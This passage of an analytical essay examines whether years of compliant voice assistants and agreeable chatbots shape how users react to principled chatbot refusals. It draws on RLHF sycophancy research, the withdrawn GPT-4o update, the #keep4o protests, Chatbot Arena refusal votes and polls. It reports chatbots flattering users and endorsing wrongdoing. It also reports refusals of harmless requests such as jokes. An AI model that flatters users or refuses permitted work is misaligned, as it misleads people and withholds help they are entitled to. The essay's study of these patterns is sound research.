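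Nobody in these reports complains that an assistant objected to a request on principle. Sharma writes that Gemini "refuses to perform familiar actions", but the examples are lost or unreliable functions. A possible exception is the people Stinson mentions who were annoyed that Siri AI wouldn't read out messages while the phone was locked. Apple may have intended that to protect privacy, in which case these users mistook a rule for a fault, as the habituation claim predicts. Stinson doesn't say whether it was intentional.

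Some complaints concern how the new assistants decline requests. One commenter quoted by Sharma was sarcastic about getting "a detailed conversation about how it can't perform that function" for things Assistant used to do easily. Others disliked the apologies and long explanations. These were technical refusals, and people were irritated at losing the function and then having to listen to an explanation of the loss. An explanation that might help in a typed conversation about fake reviews can be tiresome for someone at the stove who wants a timer.

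The clearest statement of an expectation of obedience comes from a columnist who had used Alexa for years and switched Alexa+ off after a week. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), the columnist describes naming a lamp and a brightness, only for Alexa+ to try to turn up the heating. The columnist wanted household commands carried out directly, without creative interpretation, but would rather have heard the old Alexa say it didn't know how to help than have a system get simple commands wrong. For this user, years of Alexa had made "I don't know how" quite acceptable. This is one person's opinion, and it compares an admission of inability with a wrong action, not with a principled refusal.

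Some Google Home owners also came to like Gemini more after an update made it faster, Steele reported in November 2026. One had put off switching from Assistant, expected Gemini to be horrible and planned a way back, but was pleased with how quickly the lights responded. If these owners had resented Gemini for not being obedient enough, a shorter delay would have done little to win them over.

Several people in the same discussion suspected Google of deliberately making Assistant worse so that they would move to Gemini. Google had in fact removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, so some people were comparing Gemini with a weakened Assistant and others with the better one they remembered. Even after years with a voice assistant, the people who suspected Google saw its failure to do what they asked as a company's decision rather than just a fault.

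This is weak evidence about refusals. People who post in such discussions are not typical users, and journalists pick out the most striking comments. More importantly, speakers and phones mostly get requests for music, timers and lights, which no assistant has any reason to refuse. The switches do show that people expect a command that worked on the old assistant to work on the new one. This supports part of the premise, but the expectation that carries over is one of reliability.

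### What a direct test would need

To test the premise properly, researchers would have to vary people's exposure to a compliant assistant and then measure how they react to a principled refusal from a different system. No study found so far has done this. Researchers could feasibly vary exposure for a few weeks, though not for years.

One group could get used to an assistant that carries out every request it can, and another to an equally capable one that occasionally declines a request because of a rule. Both groups would then use an unfamiliar chatbot that refuses one request and gives its reason. The researchers would ask people what they thought had happened before asking how they felt about it, since asking about annoyance first might change their explanation. A third group, with an assistant that never objects but often fails, would help to separate an expectation of obedience from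 a habit of assuming every refusal is a fault.

The experiment would need about 540 participants in two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only as strong as the correlations that Liu and colleagues found. If it found no effect, defenders of the claim could fairly reply that three weeks is too short to reproduce the effect of ten years.

A cheaper alternative is to study households during Google's move from Assistant to Gemini. Until August 2027, some will still have Assistant on their speakers while others have moved to Gemini. Researchers could show both groups the same refusals now, then question the Assistant group again after it switches. People who put off an upgrade are probably fonder of the old assistant than those who took it early, so researchers would need to account for that difference.

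## Agreeable chatbots as a newer source of the habit

Chatbots could have taught people to expect compliance even without Siri or Alexa. They tend to agree with users, flatter them and give in to them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A shop owner whose chatbot has praised every idea for two years may be unprepared when it declines to write a fake review. If the habit comes from chatbots, it is only a few years old, and people who never owned a smart speaker should have it too.

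Agreement differs from compliance, however. A chatbot can praise a plan and still decline to help with it, or carry out a task while warning that it's a bad idea. Supporting the rival view therefore requires evidence that people who get used to approval also come to expect obedience, but nearly all the research concerns approval.

### How training on preferences produces agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgments. In one common method, raters compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these choices to score replies as the raters would. The developer then trains the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score those replies higher, which can make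 the chatbot more agreeable.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found such a lean in existing preference data. A reply that matched the user's views was more likely to win, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small lean can grow. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described.)

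Suppose the shop owner wrongly believes that customers never spot fake reviews. Reply A agrees and reply B corrects the mistake. In the standard model of paired comparisons, the chance that a rater picks A depends on the gap between the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters pick the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher than the other reply, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. Training then multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes toward high scores, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, it will agree 60 percent of the time with a β of 1 and 88 percent of the time with a β of 5.

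The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake to begin with. A model that did so 1 percent of the time would still do so only 7 percent of the time at a β of 5. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can also make agreement more likely, even if corrections score better on average. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behavior in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

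Raters may not favor flattery as consistently as this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data and found that the winning replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Choosing a reply in such cases, for example one that agrees with a true statement, doesn't show a preference for flattery.

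Developers also reward qualities other than agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety among the qualities rewarded, along with whether users like the reply. This can produce a chatbot that agrees about most things and refuses a few. Its refusals may stand out more than those of a chatbot that often disagrees.

A small study suggests that people have stopped noticing how much chatbots agree with them. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down*, ran 24 creative-writing sessions with one of Google's Gemini models. In each, they invited praise by suggesting that brushing one's teeth with soda was creative. By majority vote, the three researchers found sycophancy in 22 sessions, but their individual labels scored low on a measure of agreement between raters. They think this reflects how normal compliant replies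 have become, which would be habituation in the sense that people no longer notice the norm. But the score also falls when nearly every label is the same, as they acknowledge, and three researchers don't represent the public. The model also gave unrequested moral lessons in six sessions, so even a very agreeable chatbot doesn't only approve.

### What agreeable chatbots do to their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and added another for the version published in *Science* in 2026. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, endorsed what a user had done, and found that the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community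 had said yes. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

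The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
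| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People became surer of themselves and less willing to apologize when a chatbot approved of them, and they trusted the chatbot more. Half the participants in each experiment were contradicted, either in a single reply or throughout a live chat, so the ratings for trust and reuse are also evidence of how well people tolerate contradiction. Contradiction lowered those ratings modestly. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report imply that people whom GPT-4o had criticized for eight rounds still rated its replies at about 5 out of 7 and their likelihood of using it again at about 4.7. They also described it as objective about as often as the people it had sided with did. Many of them seem to have taken the criticism as the model's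 judgment rather than a fault in the model.

Some of the difference may come from people rewarding approval rather than penalizing disapproval. The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. If they usually do, a chatbot can seem to approve of almost everything just by answering, and users will notice only its objections.

None of this shows that agreeable chatbots make people less tolerant of being contradicted or refused. Each participant dealt with one source that either approved or disapproved throughout, and the researchers didn't measure how people react when a task is refused. Eight rounds are hardly enough to form a habit, so a test of the rival view would need the same design as one for voice assistants, with weeks of agreeable conversations before the refusal.

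### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more agreeable. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

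OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

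The episode supports the account of training, since OpenAI judged that ordinary users' clicks had probably helped make the chatbot more agreeable. It provides much less evidence about habit, because the update reached users almost at once, leaving no comparison group, and lasted less than a week. OpenAI published nothing on whether people objected more to refusals afterward.

Not all users welcomed the flattery, either. Cheng and colleagues mention a public backlash against the update, and OpenAI called such behavior uncomfortable and unsettling. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. People may like an agreeable reply and still dislike a chatbot that agrees with everything, especially once they notice the pattern.

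### What users missed when GPT-4o went

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, long enough for users to form habits. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and the protests resumed. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company said the users who had asked for the model's return wanted more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth.

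*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Some people had given it a name. One wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui", and another regretted not getting to say goodbye. People who had used it for work complained that GPT-5 was less creative and that they had lost a partner they had learned to work with.

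*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or the relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its replies, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons, so the figures overlap.

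The protesters were a small and vocal group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Wu used an AI model to label the posts by reason and demand. So far, Wu has published only preliminary checks of the reason labels, based on 200 posts, and no checks of the demand labels.

### Warmth or obedience

Attachment to a warm manner is different from an expectation of obedience, since a person can grieve for a friend who often said no. Most of what the protesters wrote fits this objection, because they mourned a confidant with a "soul" rather than a servant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", and interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment instead of a rational assessment of lost capability. That interpretation seems too sweeping, given how many posts complained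 about creativity or the lack of a real substitute. But those complaints aren't about obedience either.

GPT-4o was not a compliant assistant. Li, Wang and colleagues found that when it refused harmful requests, it usually gave no reason. Its users had become attached to a chatbot that could turn them down bluntly, although those who mainly wanted company or help with writing may seldom have seen it do so.

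The accounts don't clearly separate warmth from agreement, though. Users valued GPT-4o's support "without judgement", and a companion that never judges will rarely object. Wu cites earlier interviews with 18 users of the companion app Replika, for whom acceptance and a lack of judgment were important to the relationship. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately. Agreement affected how right people felt and whether they would use the chatbot again, while a warm tone made no significant difference to either. Some people who called GPT-5 cold may therefore have been missing GPT-4o's agreement.

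A few complaints come closer to an expectation of obedience. One user quoted by Lai accused GPT-5 of deflecting blame, ignoring users' emotions and "even daring to make demands". The word "daring" implies that a chatbot has no right to make demands. But one angry post can't show how common this attitude was, and people also resent demands from colleagues they never expected to obey them.

Wu's counts allow a rougher test. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 21 percent opposed changes to the model's behavior, such as safety mechanisms, restrictions and routing. With routing, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI confirmed this in September 2025, while GPT-4o was still available. Routing resembles a principled refusal because a rule about the topic overrode the user's request.

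The dislike of restrictions seems partly separate from attachment. Only 12 percent of the posts opposing these interventions cited trust or the relationship, compared with 25 percent of the posts that demanded access to GPT-4o. More of the opposing posts cited the lack of an equivalent alternative (39 percent) or style and quality (30 percent). But the dislike may still have little to do with obedience, since Wu did not count refusals separately and many of these users may have found that the replies had got worse.

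Many protesters expected to have a choice. Lai found the language of rights in 28 percent of posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 15 percent of the others. It appeared in 52 percent of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and betrayal was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate.

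These people were angry because they knew a company had made a decision. A chatbot's refusal might cause the same resentment in someone who knows it comes from a company's rule. This would count against the malfunction reading, because recognizing the decision would make the refusal harder to accept. The resentment also wouldn't require a habit of being obeyed, since people commonly resist losing a freedom they thought they had.

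### Presenting a chatbot as a companion or a tool

How a company presents its chatbot may affect whether users see a refusal as a decision or a fault. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed each of three groups a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

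The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive and emotional capacities, but not for physical ones such as tiredness. The increase appeared again nine months later in a second study with 604 people. People who credit a chatbot with intentions should be less likely to see a refusal as a malfunction and more likely to take it personally, but this is only a prediction because neither study included a refusal. The average ratings were also low even after the companion video.

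Viewers of the tool video trusted the models' output more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). They were also more confident than people who had watched no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 against 4.70). The machine video raised this confidence too, to 5.15. People who think of a chatbot as a tool may therefore be more surprised when it declines.

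These beliefs had little effect on behavior. In the second study, participants answered eight factual questions with help from a made-up chatbot called Theta, and their answers matched Theta's 74 to 77 percent of the time whichever video they had seen. Viewers of the machine video relied somewhat less on replies that contradicted themselves. Using Theta also weakened some of the videos' effects. People who had seen the companion or tool video credited language models with less cognitive ability if they answered the questions first.

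A video of a few minutes made people more confident that a language model would do what they wanted, which poses a problem for any explanation that depends on long habit, whether with Alexa or ChatGPT. However, Chen and colleagues measured this confidence soon after the video, and the answers may partly reflect people's confidence in their own skill at giving instructions.

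## How users rate refusals, and what the public says about limits on AI

People who compare chatbots side by side vote against refusals far more often than for them, and they penalize refusals made on principle more than admissions of inability. The second finding fits poorly with the third premise, that users read a refusal as a malfunction. Yet large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they worry about harm from AI and want safety standards for the companies that make it. People may support limits in general and still dislike being refused themselves.

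### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The votes come from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now just Arena), a free website that ranks language models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a visitor types any prompt and gets responses from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor can vote for either response, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the vote. Because the responses appear side by side, a refusal is often shown right next to an answer, a contrast people don't see when they use a single chatbot.

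Pasch started with 57,477 of these comparisons and kept the 49,938 with a single prompt and two responses, because in longer conversations people may be trying to get around a refusal. Pasch searched the responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", labeled 3,500 responses by hand, and used most of those to train a language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest. The model's input included the start of the prompt as well as the response. On hand-labeled responses left out of training, its labels matched Pasch's 88 percent of the time.

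The labels separate refusals from disclaimers. In a refusal, the chatbot doesn't attempt the task, even if it suggests an alternative. In a disclaimer, it mentions a concern or a limitation but attempts the task anyway, such as by saying it doesn't encourage gambling and then providing the betting formula. Either can be ethical (based on principle) or technical (based on inability). Since a chatbot may still say "can't" when it refuses on ethical grounds, the study's comparison of principle with inability only loosely matches "won't" versus "can't".

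A response's win rate is the share of all its comparisons, including ties, in which people voted for it. Because ties count, even normal responses had a win rate of only 36 percent. They tied in 31 percent of their comparisons and lost the other 33 percent.

| Type of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
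| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, normal responses won 52 percent of the time, technical refusals 26 percent and ethical refusals 14 percent. After controlling for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt, the model and the type of opposing response, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by about 21.

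Labeling errors probably don't explain the gap. If a tenth of the responses labeled ethical refusals were really normal responses that won 36 percent of the time, the true win rate for ethical refusals would be about 5 percent, lower than the rate Pasch reported.

### Why a principle costs more than an inability

Technical refusals did considerably better with voters than ethical ones. If people disliked refusals only as malfunctions, technical refusals should have done at least as badly. The difference suggests that many voters either recognized the principle behind ethical refusals and objected to it, or disliked something else those refusals have in common.

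The result is easier to reconcile with the idea that people expect obedience, since refusing by choice defies that expectation more openly than being unable to comply. But people who feel judged would probably also mind a refusal by choice more, whatever assistants they have used before. A statement about missing data doesn't judge the user, but other refusals may. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to take a moral stance despite opening with an apology.

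Technical and ethical refusals also responded to different prompts. Pasch's example of a technical refusal responds to a request for the current price of gold. A rival model without live data could only have given a guess or an old price, so a voter might reasonably prefer the refusal. The example of an ethical refusal responds to a request for instructions on hacking a computer, which the rival model may have been able to provide. An ethical refusal may therefore deprive people of a more valuable answer.

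Many of the ethical refusals may also have been mistakes. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks for content such as violence, hate and illegal activity, and it flagged only 30 percent. The others included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool can miss harmful requests, and might well pass one for a fake review, so some refusals of unflagged prompts were probably justified. Still, people who vote against a chatbot for refusing to tell a joke aren't necessarily against principled refusals.

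Technical refusals may be more helpful too. A chatbot that can't look up the price of gold can still say where to find it, but one that won't explain hacking has less to offer instead. Pasch controlled for response length but had no measure of usefulness.

The gap also doesn't rule out that voters saw ethical refusals as malfunctions. "I cannot help with that request" gives no reason, and a voter who sees it beside a full answer may well conclude that one of the models is faulty. By comparison, "I do not have access to real time data" is easy to understand. Some voters may have penalized ethical refusals more because they found them more confusing, which would fit the premise.

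Ethical disclaimers beat normal responses 27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for technical disclaimers, and their estimated penalty was slightly smaller (7 points compared with 10). If people mainly objected to moral commentary, ethical disclaimers should have done worse. Voters seem to have tolerated a moral remark when they still got an answer, which supports the explanation that people want the answer. However, a passing remark about gambling is milder than being told that a request is wrong.

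The evidence therefore counts against the strong version of the premise, that people dislike refusals only because they see them as malfunctions. It doesn't show how many voters saw them that way, because voters never gave their reasons. A fairer comparison would use two models' replies to the same prompt, one amounting to "I can't do that" and the other to "I won't do that."

### When ethical refusals lose less

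Ethical refusals did somewhat better when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt. They won 11 percent of these comparisons and lost 43 percent, compared with 7 percent and 55 percent for unflagged prompts. For prompts about illicit activity, they won 15 percent and lost 34 percent, about the same as technical refusals overall. Users seem to penalize ethical refusals no more than technical ones when the request is plainly illegal.

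Some of that improvement may arise because the other model is also more likely to refuse a clearly harmful request, and a refusal has a better chance of winning against another refusal than against an answer. Just over half of the comparisons involving illicit activity were ties, as one would expect if both models often refused. Pasch's breakdown by topic doesn't separate cases in which both models refused from those in which only one did.

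Ethical refusals of violent and sexual prompts won only 5 percent of the time. Pasch suggests that voters may have found these refusals too restrictive, but there were only 42 sexual prompts, so 5 percent is about two wins. The two topics also have identical win, loss and tie rates, even though there were 234 violent prompts, so one set of figures may have been copied by mistake.

Even for flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won. However, the voters had a stake in the answers because they had written the prompts themselves. Someone who asks how to pick a lock wants to learn how or to see what the chatbot will do. A person who only read the exchange might have voted differently.

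Longer ethical refusals won more often. Each additional standard deviation (a measure of how much responses typically vary) in length went with a win rate 9 points higher, a large difference given the average of 8 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15 points. Ethical refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the prompt also won more often, but by only 1.6 points per standard deviation. For technical refusals, relevance made slightly more difference (2.5 points) and length had no clear effect.

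Longer refusals can include a reason, an alternative or a lecture, and these figures don't show which of them people liked. If people liked being given a reason, that would support the fifth premise, that design can change how people read a refusal, but if they liked being offered an alternative, they may just have been glad of some help. Controlled experiments such as *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) vary the wording directly, so they are better suited to separating these explanations.

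### Old votes and rising standards

Pasch's data are old for this field. They appear to come from a set of over 55,000 conversations released in May 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the Arena, for a competition to predict people's votes. The set covered more than 70 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and early versions of Gemini and Mistral. The Arena began collecting votes in April 2023, so voters were reacting to refusals from roughly the first 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. Later models word their refusals differently, and people have had much longer to get used to them.

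LMArena (2025) released newer votes on 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, with the full text of each. Its analysis covers languages, topics and changes in the models' scores, but not refusals. Repeating Pasch's study on this set would show whether the gap between ethical and technical refusals has narrowed. The newer data also separate ties from votes that both answers were bad. Pasch reports only wins, losses and ties, so a tie between two refusals could mean that the voter found both acceptable or found both bad.

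A much larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. About 17 percent of voters said both answers were bad. The reported averages imply that the figure was roughly a quarter when at least one answer was a refusal. Refusals seem to make people more likely to reject both answers, but people didn't reject both in most comparisons that included a refusal.

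The study's main finding, which bears on the idea of a shifted reference point, is that people became more likely over time to vote "both are bad" on the same two models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked only at models whose versions were fixed, and found that the share of these votes for a given pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose for all 14 pairs that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on average. In 2024, when people did choose a winner, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, so their standards had risen without changing how they ranked the models.

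Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The newcomers had presumably formed their standards by using other chatbots or hearing about them. Seeing a particularly strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next, so the change seems to have been gradual. Harder prompts and website changes did not explain it, as far as the researchers could measure them.

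This is good evidence that people's standards for chatbots can shift with experience, as the reference-point version of the habituation claim requires. However, the rise was in the quality people demanded. The trend was about the same after the researchers removed all comparisons with refusals, so refusals weren't driving it. It is unknown whether people also came to demand more compliance. The researchers couldn't tell whether people had raised their standards or were reading the answers more closely, and other things changed over those months besides the models getting better.

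### How refusals affect the choice of model

Losing a user matters more to a chatbot's developer than losing a vote. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to estimate how a chatbot's strictness affects the share of users it would attract. Their method is a discrete choice model, which economists use to infer from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product. It covers both whether people bring a safe or a risky prompt and which chatbot they then prefer, given that it might refuse.

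An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose users give a strict model a quality score of 2 and a lenient one a score of 1, and that a user chooses the strict model with probability 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the lenient model's. On safe prompts, d is 1 and users choose the strict model 73 percent of the time. On risky prompts, suppose the strict model refuses half the time and the lenient one a tenth of the time, and that each refusal lowers a model's score by 3 points. The strict model then averages 0.5 and the lenient one 0.7, so users choose the strict model only 45 percent of the time.

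Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares than open-source models, but also refused more often. The refusals let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky prompts. A rule that made all models equally strict could therefore help the proprietary ones. In the example, the strict model would get back to 73 percent if both models refused half of all risky prompts.

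The overall effect depends on how many prompts are risky. Chiang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3 percent of requests on the Arena. If those were the only risky prompts, the strict model in the example would lose less than one percentage point of its total share. But people may stop bringing risky prompts to a chatbot they expect to refuse, and a count of the remaining prompts would then understate the loss.

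Proprietary models are also probably no longer the strict ones. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of various models on 166 prompts that leading models typically refuse. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except on a few dangerous topics where refusing raises the score. Grok 4, a proprietary model, scored 51, while DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are published for anyone to run, scored 28 and 22. The two lowest-scoring models, at about 5, were OpenAI's own open models. Hermes 4 had the highest score, 57, but its developers wrote the test.

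These results show that people will trade some quality for compliance, but they don't show whether habituation is the reason. A person might take a single question to a more lenient chatbot and happily use the strict one for everything else, and that willingness to keep using it is part of acceptance. Arena voters also don't choose which models they see, so the market shares are estimates that leave out price, brand and the trouble of switching.

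### Public support for limits

Polls in the fall of 2026 found strong support in the United States for restraining AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view at 64 percent. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

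These questions concern companies and the pace of development, not how a chatbot should respond to a harmful request. A person could want independent safety standards and still think a chatbot should answer every question an adult asks it, or could want chatbots to refuse harmful requests without wanting to slow development. No national poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked directly whether AI systems should decline such requests.

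The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. It found that their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of the behavior it wants. OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The Model Spec covers much more than refusals, so general agreement with it is weak evidence of support for refusals. OpenAI also had an interest in finding that people agreed with its document.

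A later OpenAI dataset from the same project could be more useful. Participants rated what a model should do or avoid in a given situation, and the size of the rating showed how much they cared. Some of the prompts came from parts of the Model Spec about staying within bounds and refusing neutrally. Ratings for these prompts could show whether people dislike refusals in general or only preachy ones.

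The polls and the votes are compatible, because someone who tells a pollster that AI needs limits is probably thinking of what other people might do with it. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. On the Arena, voters judge refusals of their own requests, and most of the refused prompts hadn't been flagged. The shop owner can sincerely want safeguards against fraud and still be annoyed when a chatbot won't write a five-star review.

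People who support limits on AI evidently don't think machines should do whatever anyone tells them, so habituation from years of using Siri and Alexa can't have left them with that belief. They could still expect AI to obey their own requests, which they know to be well meant. Neither the polls nor the votes measure acceptance directly. The polls come closest to measuring whether people regard limits as legitimate, while the votes show how satisfied people were with a single response.

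### Whether Arena voters resemble the public

Arena voters chose to visit a website for comparing language models, which suggests an unusual interest in AI, so they are not a representative sample. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, and 77 percent of the conversations were in English. In the data that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, the most active 1 percent of voters cast 22 percent of the votes. The polls, by contrast, survey Americans in general, including people who rarely or never use a chatbot.

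Some visitors to the Arena want an answer, but others want to find out how the models differ, and a provocative question is a quick way to do that. A tester who gets a refusal hasn't lost anything they needed and usually has another response to read, so the refusal should annoy them less than it would at work. But a tester looking for the more capable model may treat any refusal as a failed test.

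On balance, Arena votes probably overstate how much the public dislikes principled refusals. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of Americans said that AI was having a negative effect on society, and only 11 percent said that it was positive. People that wary of AI are unlikely to vote on Arena, and may be more willing than enthusiasts to see a chatbot refuse. But they may also have less practice at recognizing refusals. Regular Arena voters have seen many and should know that models follow rules, so the public could be more likely than those voters to mistake a refusal for a malfunction.

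However, the votes can affect which models other users get. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, allows developers to test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. A developer who tests a stricter version and a more lenient one can see which voters prefer. If voters still vote against refusals as they did in Pasch's data, the developer has a reason to release the lenient version.

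## What a refusal means to the person refused

Votes on Chatbot Arena show how much people dislike a refusal, but not what they think has happened. A shop owner who asks for a fake review and reads "I can't help with that" may conclude that the chatbot is broken, that the company behind it forbids fake reviews, or that the chatbot thinks the owner is dishonest. The habituation claim depends on people usually concluding that the chatbot is broken.

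### A fault, a rule or a judgment

An owner who takes the refusal for a fault will probably feel puzzled or irritated, as people do with a frozen screen, and reload the page, reword the request or try again later. The owner has nobody to argue with and no reason to feel ashamed. If the owner takes it for a company rule, any annoyance will probably be with the company. Some people will accept the rule and write the review themselves, while others will look for a way around it, complain or try a chatbot with looser rules. An owner who feels judged will probably be hurt or indignant, and is likely to claim a good reason for the request, argue or stop telling the chatbot things.

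People's behavior after a refusal often fits more than one of these readings. Someone may switch to another chatbot because the first seemed broken, strict or rude, and may reword a request to clear up a misunderstanding or to get past a filter. People can also hold two readings at once, knowing that a company wrote the rule but still feeling insulted.

Interviews with people who confided in chatbots suggest that a chatbot's disapproval can be hard to shrug off, even for those who doubt that a machine can judge them. Many people have such doubts. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021), 370 people read about a robot that advised a repairman on whether to divert a runaway train, which would kill one miner but save four. When asked how much blame the robot deserved, 39 percent rejected the idea that a robot could be blamed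 at all.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

*Beyond the Single Turn* gives the fullest account of how refusals feel. It draws on an August 2025 survey in the United States of 32 people who had used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer counselors. Only 13 of the users said they had met a refusal themselves. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals. They defined a refusal as any response that failed to engage with a request in the way the user expected, so a change of subject could count.

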